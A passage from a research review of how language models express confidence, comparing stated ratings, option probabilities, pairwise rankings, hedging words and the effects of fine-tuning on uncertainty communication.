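It also assumes that noise in the rating doesn't affect the later decision, which is much more doubtful. Suppose two answers both have an option probability of 0.7, but the model mistakenly rates one at 0.8 and the other at 0.6. If it passes on everything below 0.7, it gives the first answer and withholds the second. The residuals, +0.1 and -0.1, predict the decision perfectly although they contain no information about correctness. In Kumaran's own version of the noisy-estimate reading, the model passes when its rating falls below a threshold, so noise in the rating would affect whether it passes.

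A stable error can have this effect, but random noise that varies between requests can't, because the rating and the decision came from separate requests. For example, familiarity with a topic might make a model overconfident in its answers, both when it rates them and when it decides whether to give them. A person with the same mistaken belief would be honest in both formats. The residual test therefore counts against the view that the rating consists of evidence plus fresh noise, but it doesn't distinguish readiness to answer from a sincere misjudgement.

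Some of the extra agreement may also come from the prompts. The prompts that asked for a rating by label and for a decision both began with a question and "an answer you previously provided", while the prompt used to measure the option probability included no earlier answer. Kim and Kang's results show that the text before an answer can change how well a confidence measure works, even when the answer stays the same.

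When Kumaran removed the warning from the decision prompt, GPT-4o's passes on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but the median gaps stayed about the same, at +0.16 for labels, +0.20 for numbers and +0.01 for option probability. Changing the prompt moved the cut-off for passing but did not remove the link between ratings and passes.

He also ran the label test on four models that write out their reasoning before answering, using four question sets. The gap was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16. The residual test is less informative for these models because option probability is a poor stand-in for evidence after long reasoning. Labels separated right from wrong answers better than option probability did in four of the seven combinations where he had both measures. The models also saw their earlier reasoning both when they rated the answer and when they decided whether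 to give it, so a convincing but wrong argument could have raised both the rating and the chance of giving the answer.

The phrase "almost certain" in one of these models' replies is better evidence that the model would give the same answer again than that the answer is right, though Kumaran doesn't claim that ratings contain no information about correctness.

### How the other options change confidence

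In multiple choice, the model's confidence in one answer depends on what else is on the list. The output layer gives each option a score $z_i$ and turns the scores into probabilities by

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If we count only the listed options, their probabilities must add up to 1. An option's probability can therefore rise because the alternatives became less plausible, without any new evidence in its favour.

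The wrong options, or *distractors*, in the SimpleQA questions show how much this can matter. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, an earlier paper by Kumaran and four colleagues, gives the example of a question about who received an engineering award in 2010. The right answer is Sugeno, and the distractors are Kazuo Tanaka (a similar answer), Linus Pauling (a less similar one) and "Golden Gate" (not a person).

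In the later experiment, the similar distractor accounted for between 76% and 84% of each model's wrong answers on these questions, compared with a third if errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options. GPT-4o chose the right answer 64% of the time, the similar distractor 28% and the other two together 8%. Its option probability therefore mostly measures how well it can tell the right answer from the similar distractor. Replacing that distractor with another "Golden Gate" could raise GPT-4o's accuracy to as high as 92% without any change in what it knows about engineering awards.

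In the earlier experiments, Kumaran and his colleagues listed passing as a fifth option, so it shared the total probability with the four answers. They selected two groups of 25 questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly, one where its best answer was much more probable than passing and one where the difference was small. The best answer and passing had average probabilities of 0.64 and 0.12 in the first group, and 0.29 and 0.27 in the second. If we remove the fifth option and share out its probability among the answers in proportion, the best answer rises to $0.64/0.88 = 0.73$ in the first group and $0.29/0.73 = 0.40$ in the second.

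The prompt told the model to choose this fifth option if it saw no clearly correct answer, so a choice of 5 could mean "I'm not sure" or "none of the above". The prompt also warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. This warning gives an honest reporter a reason to be less confident. The quiz contestant's belief in Jefferson rose from 0.55 to 0.73 because she trusted the list and could rule out Madison. If she learns that the right answer may be missing, Madison is possible again and her belief should fall back towards 0.55.

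The order of the options can also affect confidence. Kumaran and his colleagues ran GPT-4o 20 times on the same questions with the options in different positions, and both its accuracy and its confidence varied with the order. A single option probability therefore partly reflects the option's position. Averaging over several orders would reduce this effect, but a percentage stated for only one order is uncorrected.

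### Judging each answer separately

When a model judges each option in a separate yes/no question, a higher probability of "yes" means a lower probability of "no" for that option, but the "yes" probabilities for different options don't have to add up to 100%. In an experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, models' confidence in the four options of a question added up to well over 100% in every format they used. One cause may be *agreement bias*, a tendency to answer "yes" or "true" regardless of the statement.

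Models have similar trouble rejecting statements in multiple-choice questions. In *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition*, Junias and Pacheco (2026) tested models on questions whose options each combine two answers. For "What would you use to write on a whiteboard?", an option might be "a marker and chalk", which is wrong because chalk doesn't work. Other options join the two answers with "or" or "neither/nor". Exactly one of the four options is right.

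Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, answered 69% of the commonsense questions with "and" correctly, 55% of those with "or", and only 13% of those with "neither/nor". Random guessing would have scored 25%. In a "neither/nor" question, each wrong option names at least one answer that fits the question, and the right option names none. A score so far below chance suggests that the model often chose an option because it named a fitting answer, as if "neither" were missing.

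Junias and Pacheco then asked the model about each answer separately. The model compared a statement with its negation, such as that you would use chalk to write on a whiteboard and that you would not. A separate program combined these judgements according to the rules for "and", "or" and "neither/nor", and required exactly one option to be right. Accuracy on the "neither/nor" questions rose to 75%. So the model usually had the information it needed to reject the wrong options, but its letter choices contradicted its judgements of the individual answers.

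They compared this *paired choice* with three other ways of asking about the same answers. In the first, the model judged the positive and the negative statement as true or false in separate requests. In the second, it made the paired choice five times with some randomness, and they counted how often it chose each statement. In the third, it rated each statement from 0 to 10 in a separate request.

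When the two statements got separate scores, Junias and Pacheco divided the score for the positive one, $r^+$, by the total:

$$s^+ = \frac{r^+}{r^+ + r^-}.$$

This partly corrects for agreement bias. Suppose a model gives "chalk works" a 0.9 probability of being true and "chalk does not work" 0.6. It has agreed with both statements, and the corrected score for chalk is $0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6$. For a marker, it gives 0.8 and 0.2, so the corrected score is 0.8. Chalk scores higher on the first statement alone, but the correction reverses the order. Agreement bias can therefore raise every score and, when it is stronger for some statements than for others, also change the ranking of answers.

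The table gives the resulting scores on the commonsense questions and on a second set about short texts. (The measure is macro-F1, which was almost identical to the percentage of correct choices for the paired method on the 8B model.)

| How the model judged each answer | 8B, commonsense | 8B, texts | 70B, commonsense | 70B, texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired choice | 75.8 | 72.2 | 77.8 | 81.4 |
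| Separate true/false | 73.9 | 66.8 | 78.2 | 84.0 |
| Five sampled choices | 71.7 | 66.9 | 75.0 | 76.3 |
| Number from 0 to 10 | 53.5 | 48.0 | 72.4 | 78.6 |

For the 8B model, the number format scored more than 20 points below paired choice. For Llama 3.3 70B, the gap shrank to 5.4 points on one set and 2.8 on the other, and separate true/false questions did slightly better than paired choice. Small models' poor results with numbers may therefore reflect a weakness of those models, not a general defect of the format. These scores measure how useful each format was for choosing an option, not how well the formats agreed with each other.

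The separate judgements often conflicted. When Junias and Pacheco accepted every answer that the 8B model scored above 0.5, they ended up with either no accepted answer or more than one in 58% of the commonsense questions and 65% of the text questions. Ordinary mistakes could account for most of these conflicts, even without any bias towards "yes". Each question had between five and six different answers on average, and the model judged about 83% of them correctly. If its errors were independent, about two thirds of the questions would contain at least one error.

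Scores for separate answers also became more accurate when Junias and Pacheco took account of the other answers to the same question. A score of 0.91 is much stronger evidence for an answer when the other scores are near 0.2 than when they are near 0.9. On the commonsense questions, adjusting each score by its own value alone reduced the Brier score from 0.192 to 0.168. Using its rank and distance from the other scores as well reduced it to 0.146. On the text questions, this extra information hardly helped. Adjusting by value alone reduced the Brier score from 0.190 to 0.149, and adding the extra information reduced it to 0.145.

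### Ranking questions by confidence

A confidence ranking compares a model's confidence across different questions, rather than across different answers to one question. Shrivastava and colleagues tested this method on five models, using 250 questions from each of 14 multiple-choice sets. In the main comparison, they paired each question with 15 others chosen at random and recorded which one in each pair the model was more confident about.

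They tried three ways of turning wins into scores. The simplest is the *Elo* system used in chess. Every question starts with a rating of 1,000, and the expected chance that question *i* beats question *j* is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/K}}.$$

The winner then gains $K(1-P)$ points, where $P$ was its expected chance of winning, and the loser drops by the same amount. For example, if $K = 100$ and two new questions meet, each has a 50% expected chance, so the winner goes to 1,050 and the loser to 950. If the same question wins again, it gains only 9 points, because its expected chance of winning was 91%. If it loses, it drops by 91. Surprising results change the ratings most. The program goes through all the results several times until the ratings settle.

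The Bradley–Terry model sets all the ratings at once to the values that make the observed wins most likely. A question that won every comparison would get an infinite rating, so Shrivastava and colleagues added a penalty for extreme values. *TrueSkill*, the third system, stores an average and a measure of uncertainty for each question. The choice of system made little difference. For Llama 3.1 405B, the three average scores were 0.819, 0.821 and 0.823.

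These scores are the average accuracy as the model skips more and more of its least confident answers. For each model, the table shows the change in score, in percentage points, from each of two other methods to the best ranking system. One method is a direct confidence rating from 0 to 1, and the other samples 15 answers with ratings and combines them.

| Model | Compared with a direct rating | Compared with combined samples |
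|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | +6.1 | +4.9 |
| GPT-4 | +4.1 | +1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +3.2 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | +3.2 | +1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +1.1 | -0.1 |

Ranking beat direct ratings for every model, but much of the advantage may come from its finer scale. If a model rates half of its answers 0.9, those answers are tied, and Shrivastava and colleagues broke such ties at random. Combining 15 samples also breaks many ties, and for GPT-4 it removed about three quarters of ranking's advantage. For Llama, ranking kept most of its advantage, so the finer scale is a less convincing explanation. All five models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer models may give better direct ratings, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet apparently already did.

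How well ranking worked also depended on the subject of the questions. On college chemistry, Llama's score rose from 0.585 with direct ratings to about 0.75 with ranking. But on the three sets of questions about common sense and common misconceptions, combined samples scored higher than every ranking system.

For Llama, the advantage of comparisons over combined samples grew from 2.2 points with five requests per question to 4.9 with 15, as you would expect if individual comparisons are noisy and averaging removes some of the noise. For GPT-4o, the advantage stopped growing at ten requests. Asking GPT-4o to reason before each comparison lowered its score from 87.2% to 86.8%, because the model sometimes invented evidence and became confident in both answers.

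In another test, GPT-4o saw each pair of questions without its answers and said which question was harder for it. The ranking based on these choices scored 81.9%, against 84.0% for direct ratings made with the answers available. A good part of a confidence ranking can therefore come from how difficult the questions look rather than from checking the answers. The familiarity bias that Fox and Levav found in people's direct comparisons could also affect such rankings.

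Shrivastava and colleagues rescaled the final scores so that the lowest-scoring question in a set got 0 and the highest got 1. Even if a model were 99% confident in every answer, one of them would still get 0, so a score of 0 doesn't mean that the model had low confidence in that answer. A ranking only compares answers with one another, so it can't show whether a model is overconfident in general.

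A ranking can score better than the model's percentages without contradicting them. Suppose a model gives 90% to three answers and 80% to a fourth. Three of the six possible pairs are ties at 90%, and the model can rank those answers in any order without contradicting itself. In the other three pairs, it contradicts its percentages only if it ranks the 80% answer higher. If the ranking differs from the percentages only in sorting the tied answers, and sorts them well, its score improves while the two formats remain compatible.

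A direct test would count how often the model prefers the answer to which it gave the lower percentage, and would repeat each comparison with the two questions swapped to allow for noise and position. Such preferences would hardly matter if they occurred mainly between answers rated 90% and 92%. If they were frequent between answers rated 90% and 60%, they would be much stronger evidence that percentages and comparisons don't express the same degree of belief.

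## Hedging words in models' ordinary answers

Models give percentages, labels and rankings when asked how confident they are, but most users never ask. These users see doubt only when a model writes "probably" or "I think" in the answer itself. Such a hedge is informative if the model uses it at roughly the same level of confidence each time, even if a person would use it at a different level. For example, if a model wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 90% sure, and only then, anyone who knew this could interpret its "perhaps" as 90% confidence.

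### The agreement behind each hedge

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models have a consistent code of this kind, even a private one. They ran 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets that ranged from obscure trivia to school science. The procedure had four steps:

1. A second model picked out the hedge in each sentence of an answer. Sentences without a hedge formed their own category, and the researchers discarded sentences with more than one.
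2. The tested model answered the same question 20 more times.
3. A judge model compared the original sentence with each new answer, which counted as 1 if it was consistent, 0 if it was not and 0.5 if the judge couldn't tell. The average is the sentence's sampling agreement, $a(s)$.
4. For each hedge *h*, they averaged the agreement over all *S* sentences in a dataset that contained it:

$$\mathrm{MIC}(h) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s \text{ contains } h} a(s).$$

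They call this average the *marker internal confidence*. If a model writes "probably" in three sentences with agreement of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the value for "probably" is 0.7. Here are some of the values for Qwen3-32B:

| Hedge | SimpleQA (hard trivia) | PopQA (people and works, many obscure) | MMLU (57 subjects) | SciQ (science exams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
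| likely | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| presumably | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| apparently | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| might | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Agreement varies far more between datasets (the columns) than between hedging words (the rows). It is much higher for "might" in a science answer than for "probably" in an answer to hard trivia. Across all 11 datasets, the value for "possibly" ranged from 0.24 to 0.89.

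The other models showed a similar pattern. When Liu and Cohan used a hedge's average agreement to predict the agreement of new sentences from the same dataset, the typical error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. When they used the average from a different dataset, the typical error was between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, the error rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but this doesn't show that it chose its hedges well, because the agreement behind its different hedges varied by only about 8% of the average. Almost any hedge would have predicted the agreement behind almost any sentence. In 12 of the 13 models, agreement varied more between datasets for the same hedge than between hedges within the same dataset, though often only slightly.

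An honest speaker who always used each hedging word for the same range of beliefs would still show some of this shift. Suppose the quiz contestant says "likely" for any belief from 0.6 to 0.9. Most of those beliefs will be near 0.9 on easy questions and near 0.6 on hard ones, so the average belief behind her "likely" depends on the quiz, but it always stays between 0.6 and 0.9. Qwen3-32B's "possibly" averages 0.24 on one dataset and 0.89 on another. A single fixed range would have to cover most of the scale to allow both averages, and a listener would then learn very little from the word.

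The prompt may have caused part of the problem. Its instructions were to convey uncertainty by "precisely hedging your answer" and to give only the hedged answer. With this prompt, Qwen3-32B wrote that the gas in carbonated drinks is likely carbon dioxide, even though all of its other answers agreed. A model that has to hedge easy answers will attach hedges to near-certainties, which raises the averages on easy datasets and narrows the gaps between words. The models left some sentences unhedged, so they didn't follow the instructions strictly, but the hedges they did use were not spontaneous.

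Liu and Cohan tried another prompt on four models, adding a statement that the model had excellent awareness of its own confidence. The differences between hedges became smaller in all four.

Agreement is also difficult to measure for vague sentences, because they are hard to contradict. Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain" that the handball player Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade. This sentence got an agreement of 1.00, while sentences with that hedge averaged 0.35. An answer that named another city would not strictly contradict a sentence that only expresses doubt. If the judge didn't count such answers as contradictions, it gave weak hedges too much agreement and hid some of the difference between them and strong ones. Sampling agreement can also be higher than an honest speaker's confidence, as it was for the quiz contestant.

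### Whether the hedges keep their order

A model could still be fairly consistent if its hedges kept the same order everywhere, with "probably" always above "possibly". To test this, Liu and Cohan ranked each model's hedges by agreement in every dataset and averaged the rank correlations between pairs of datasets. At first the order looked stable. The correlation was 0.68 or higher in 11 of the 13 models. But these rankings included the unhedged sentences as if "no hedge" were one more expression. When the researchers left them out, the correlation fell in 11 models:

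| Model | With unhedged sentences | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Adding one entry to the six hedges in the earlier table can raise the rank correlation between PopQA and SimpleQA. For the six hedges, the squared rank differences add up to 32, so the correlation is $1 - 192/210 = 0.09$. If unhedged sentences were added and had the highest agreement in both datasets, the squared differences would still add up to 32, but with seven entries the correlation would be $1 - 192/336 = 0.43$.

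The low correlations don't necessarily mean that models contradict themselves. On SimpleQA, five of Qwen3-32B's six hedges lie between 0.56 and 0.61, so their order is close to arbitrary. "Probably" and "likely" are near-synonyms, so there is little reason to expect a stable ranking of the two. The models mostly lack a graded scale of hedges. In most of them, the presence of a hedge is a fairly dependable signal, but the choice of hedge adds much less information.

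Hedges also give some indication of correctness when researchers score them by how people interpret them. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human ratings of 115 expressions, averaging 336 ratings each, and used them to score the hedges of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. These scores separated right from wrong answers better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, and worse than chance in the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics. These hedges were also prompted, with a list of expressions and five worked examples.

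Duan and colleagues then learned a separate value for each hedge from the model's own right and wrong answers. For an answer with one hedge of value *c*, the quantity they minimized is

$$-z\ln c - (1-z)\ln(1-c),$$

where *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 80% of the "likely" answers are right, the average is lowest at $c = 0.8$. Apart from some smoothing between hedges with similar meanings, the method therefore gives each hedge the share of right answers that go with it, much like the conversion from the answer key that Tian and colleagues tried in 2023. This improved the predictions, but such values may not carry over to new questions. In eight of the 13 models that Liu and Cohan tested, the agreement behind a hedge had a correlation of 0.60 or more with the model's accuracy on the dataset, so a value learned on easy questions will probably be too high for hard ones.

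### Translating words into numbers and back

A model might use hedges inconsistently because it hasn't learned clear meanings for them, which is sometimes true of small models. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* describes an experiment in which 19 models gave a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions, with no other context. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do and matched people almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The models' numbers were also more symmetrical, with "likely" and "unlikely" adding up to about 96, closer to 100 than the human total of 85.

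The researchers then gave the same models a number drawn at random and asked for a word or short phrase that described it. In a separate request, they asked what number that phrase represented. If a model turns 82 into "very likely" and "very likely" into 90, the error is 8. A model that always ended at 50 would have an average error of 25. Some error is unavoidable, because a model that uses only *k* different values, evenly spaced, will be off by $25/k$ on average.

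GPT-5.5 used 15 values, so its lowest possible error was 1.7. Its actual error was 4.5, and GPT-5's was 4.6. Four small models did worse than a constant answer of 50, and Llama 3 8B had the largest error, at 27.7. One of the four, GPT-5.4 nano, sometimes reversed the scale when it had to explain its numbers, and in one case concluded that "impossible" meant 90%.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, studied how models turn numbers into words in a more practical setting. They gave nine models 100 simulated predictions at a time, for example of the chance of a flood, and asked them to pick one of seven words for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. Most models usually repeated their choice when given the same numbers again, and GPT-5.4 always did.

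Matching stronger words to higher numbers was harder. The study's calibration score measures how often a model does this, and it is lower if the model leaves some words unused. For likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1, and its words were close to published expert definitions. Qwen3-32B came next with 0.78. For certainty, no model scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37.

The second result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. The models mostly used "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", however spread out the numbers were. But even the widest distributions had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, and the prompt didn't define how much spread counts as "highly uncertain". When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the same choices against the variance of the predictions instead of the parameter they had used to generate the predictions, GPT-5.4's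 score rose from 0.37 to 0.57.

The stronger models can translate likelihoods into words and back quite reliably, but they are less reliable when they describe their own answers. GPT-5 was tested on both. Its round-trip error was under 5 points on a scale of 100, yet the agreement behind its hedges was off by 0.26 on average when the dataset changed. The two figures measure different things, and the models may have run with different settings, but a poor grasp of the vocabulary probably doesn't explain the second. A model can read "unlikely" as about 20% every time and still use it in answers with very different levels of confidence.

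Context can also change how a model interprets a hedge. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* cites work by Belem and colleagues, who found that models give the same expression a higher number when it is attached to a statement they treat as true. People do this too, but much less. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) therefore score the whole statement instead of giving each hedge one number. They describe the statement by a distribution of the probabilities different readers might infer from it.

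### Hedges that nobody asked for

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, studied the hedges that models write without being asked. Five open models answered 142 factual questions under a prompt that asked only for accurate and concise answers. Two raters sorted the answers by wording, and 75.3% of the wrong ones had no hedge. The figure ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super.

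That is probably an overestimate, because the raters counted only expressions such as "I think" and "might" as hedges. They counted answers with "likely" or "generally", such as "It was likely Jefferson", as unhedged. The request for concise answers may also have discouraged hedging.

The hedges that did appear were informative. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, and the link between hedging and error remained after Sadi and colleagues allowed for differences between questions and between models. It is hard to square this with the view that unprompted hedges are pure decoration. They were just too rare to catch most errors. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. For a signal that is either present or absent,

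$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.247 - 0.111}{2} = 0.57,$$

close to the 0.56 that the study reports for its three classes of wording. Even if the models had never hedged a right answer, the score would have been only 0.62.

Each question also had a second version with a crucial detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the full questions. But they hedged 27.3% of these wrong answers, compared with 22.3% of the wrong answers to the full questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 27 of 471 answers mentioned the missing detail or stated an assumption about it.

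The models often responded to the gap in the question by asking for clarification, which is a kind of pass. When they did answer, their wording hardly reflected the gap. Counting only hedges would therefore make the models seem much less responsive to the gap than counting only passes would.

### Hedged text and firm choices

A model may write "I think it was Jefferson, though I'm not certain" in a conversation and then pick "(B)" in a multiple-choice test. The two replies are compatible even though only the first is hedged, because a letter alone can't express uncertainty. To find a real conflict, a researcher has to compare the hedge with something that can vary by degree, such as the probability the model assigns to its chosen option, or let the model decline to answer.

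A model may assign a high probability to option (B) but give a different answer when it responds in a sentence. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) cites two studies by Wang and colleagues on this problem. In one, the option with the highest first-token probability often differed from the answer the model then wrote, especially in models that were worse at following instructions. In the other, written answers changed less than first-token probabilities when the researchers reordered the options or altered the question.

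Limiting models to one word doesn't usually change their answer, at least on questions where they have a strong favourite. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compares 105 models' responses to requests such as "Name a tree", with and without a one-word limit. Oak made up 94% of the one-word answers and 95% of the free ones. Names of people were an exception. For example, the most common painter was Picasso in one-word answers and van Gogh in free replies. The comparison used the first answer that each free reply settled on, so it doesn't show whether the free replies were more hesitant.

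Questions about values produce the most striking contrasts. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, mentions a spot check in an earlier test, CDEval, in which five out of six free replies from GPT-4 favoured neither side. Six replies are too few to establish how common this is, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%.

The larger studies that *GYROval* reviews disagree about how forced choice affects such answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' survey answers were close to random after correcting for the models' preferences for certain letters and positions. If that holds generally, a firm "(A)" on a question of values reflects no preference, and the balanced paragraph is the better guide to the model. Kabir and colleagues found that cultural leanings became stronger when they removed the fixed choices, which suggests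 that the choices had been hiding some of those leanings. Moore and colleagues found models relatively consistent between multiple-choice and open questions, so the letter and the paragraph would both be usable evidence if that result holds.

None of these results can show whether training caused the hesitation, because opinion questions have no agreed correct answers. On factual questions, researchers can check whether hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones, as Sadi and colleagues did, and so learn whether the hedging or the firmness is warranted. When a model writes a balanced paragraph about whether people should put family before career and then picks "family", researchers have no error rates to compare.

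A balanced answer may not express uncertainty. A model can have high confidence that people disagree about family and career, and its answer may describe that disagreement. It may also have learned to avoid taking sides on contested topics, regardless of how likely it rates each side to be true. When it then has to pick a letter, it answers a different question, roughly "Which would you choose if you had to?", so its choice doesn't contradict the balanced answer.

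Opinion questions can still show whether a choice is stable. If the model picks "family" when it is option (A) and "career" when the order is reversed, its choice reflects the position of the options. If it picks "family" in both orders, and its free replies also favor family whenever they take a side, the model favors the same option in both formats. This is a weaker finding than agreement about confidence, because it doesn't show how strong the preference is or whether the careful wording is related to doubt.

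## Training experiments

To test whether training can tie confidence to a format, researchers can train a model on one format and test it on another. If training improves an estimate that the model uses in both formats, its stated confidence should become more accurate in both. If training only changes how the model fills in one kind of reply, its confidence in the other format should not change.

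### Training on percentages and on comparisons

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) ran this test in both directions on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. In one format, the model answered a question and rated its confidence from 0 to 1, equivalent to a percentage. In the other, it saw two questions, said which one it was more confident of answering correctly, and then answered both.

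They built the training examples from each model's own answers:

1. The model answered every question ten times with some randomness, and the researchers recorded the most common answer and its sampling agreement.
2. For each level of agreement, the researchers worked out how often the most common answer was right. On MMLU-Pro, for instance, an agreement of 8 out of 10 might go with an accuracy of only 35%.
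3. In *percentage training*, the model learned to write the most common answer followed by that accuracy, with a random shift of up to 0.05 either way.
4. In *pairwise training*, the model saw two questions and learned to name the one with the higher agreement.

Both kinds of training therefore used the same information. As long as accuracy rises with agreement, they also taught the model to rank questions by confidence in nearly the same order.

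The training questions came from MMLU-Pro, the school mathematics set GSM8K and the trivia set TriviaQA. The researchers tested the models on new questions from these sets and on three sets not used in training: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MetaMedQA (medicine) and LegalBench (law). They scored the percentages by AUROC. For the comparisons, the main score was the share of pairs in which the model picked the question with the higher agreement, so random guessing would again score 0.5.

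On the unfamiliar subjects, percentage training raised the AUROC of GPT-4.1-mini's percentages by 0.05. Pairwise training changed it by -0.02, which could be chance. Pairwise training raised the model's ranking score by 0.07, and percentage training changed that score by -0.02. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned the two tasks as separate routines rather than as two ways of expressing the same uncertainty.

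These figures alone don't isolate the effect of the format, because the main results for the untrained format come only from unfamiliar subjects. A model might fail there because the subject is new, the format is new, or both. The supplementary results include the untrained format on familiar subjects. Each figure in the table is the average change over three question sets, compared with the untrained model. All the trained models in the table were trained on the three subjects together.

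| Model | Format tested | Subjects | After percentage training | After pairwise training | After joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Percentages | Familiar | +0.17 | +0.04 | +0.16 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Percentages | New | +0.05 | -0.02 | +0.08 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Comparisons | Familiar | +0.02 | +0.11 | +0.11 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Comparisons | New | -0.02 | +0.07 | +0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Percentages | Familiar | +0.15 | -0.02 | +0.17 |
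| Llama 3.1 70B | Percentages | New | +0.07 | 0.00 | +0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Comparisons | Familiar | 0.00 | +0.15 | +0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Comparisons | New | 0.00 | +0.13 | +0.09 |

The failure to transfer can't be due to the new subjects, because training in the same format did help on them. Llama showed essentially no transfer in either direction, even on familiar subjects. GPT-4.1-mini showed some transfer on familiar subjects. Pairwise training raised the AUROC of its percentages by 0.04, about a quarter of the gain from percentage training. Most of the improvement from pairwise training came from MMLU-Pro, where AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.60. It is therefore fair to say that there was no reliable transfer between formats, though saying there was none would be too strong for GPT-4.1-mini.

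The small decline in GPT-4.1-mini's ranking score is less conclusive than it looks because the score is measured against sampling agreement, not correct answers. Steyvers and colleagues also took pairs of questions where the model answered exactly one correctly, and counted how often it had picked that question beforehand. By that measure, percentage training changed the results on the three unfamiliar sets by -0.03, +0.08 and +0.04, and the researchers' pooled estimate of the change is 0.00.

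### One estimate or two?

The two formats also differ in when the model judges its confidence. In the percentage format, it writes its answer first and can consider that answer when judging. In a comparison, it chooses between the questions before answering either, so it has to go by how hard they look. (Shrivastava and colleagues showed the model its own answers in their main comparison.) This difference in timing may explain some of the lack of transfer. An experiment that showed the model the same answers in both formats could rule out this explanation and would need few resources.

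But even a complete lack of transfer wouldn't prove that the model has two separate estimates. A model could have one internal estimate for each question and use different weights to convert it into a percentage and into a choice. Percentage training might adjust only the weights that produce the percentage, which would improve the percentages without changing the choices or the estimate. Steyvers and colleagues leave open whether joint training makes the two tasks share more of the same information or only helps the model express information it already had.

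Joint training, on examples of both kinds, improved both formats in both models. For GPT-4.1-mini, it did better on new subjects than either kind of training alone. For Llama, it improved the percentages, but the ranking score on new subjects was 0.66, compared with 0.69 after pairwise training alone and an average of 0.57 for the untrained model.

Steyvers and colleagues compared each format with an outside standard rather than with the other format. Nobody has shown that the jointly trained models' numbers and choices agree, which would require checking whether a model gives the higher number to the question it picks.

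### How the targets set the level of doubt

Training had a more predictable effect on the level of the percentages than on their order. On MMLU-Pro, percentage training reduced GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error from 0.61 to 0.05. When Steyvers and colleagues used raw sampling agreement as the target instead of the accuracy corresponding to that agreement, the error was 0.31. AUROC, which measures how well the percentages rank correct answers above incorrect ones, was about the same with either target.

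Researchers disagree about what a model's stated confidence should be trained to match. Steyvers and colleagues contrast their method with that of Eikema and colleagues (2025), who train models to express uncertainty that matches how often their own sampled answers agree, without using the correct answers. Confidence trained this way is *faithful* to how consistently the model answers, whereas confidence trained on accuracy indicates how often such answers are right.

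A developer could train a model's hedges by the first method and its percentages by the second. For an MMLU-Pro question with an agreement of 0.8, the model might then write "it's very probably interference" in a sentence but give 35% when asked for a number. A user would call that a contradiction, even though both replies would follow from the same ten answers and the two formats could still rank the questions identically.

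Training can also make models less confident than they should be. To get a good spread of targets, Steyvers and colleagues removed many of the questions on which the model always gave the same answer. The remaining questions were hard for GPT-4.1-mini, which correctly answered 30% of the MMLU-Pro test questions, 21% of the mathematics questions and 49% of the trivia questions. TruthfulQA was much easier for it, at about 80%. After percentage training, calibration error on TruthfulQA rose from 0.10 to 0.18 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.08 to 0.18 for Llama, although AUROC went up slightly for both. The models had probably learned to state low numbers in general. If so, only the level of the numbers is a trained artifact in the strict sense, because their order still helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

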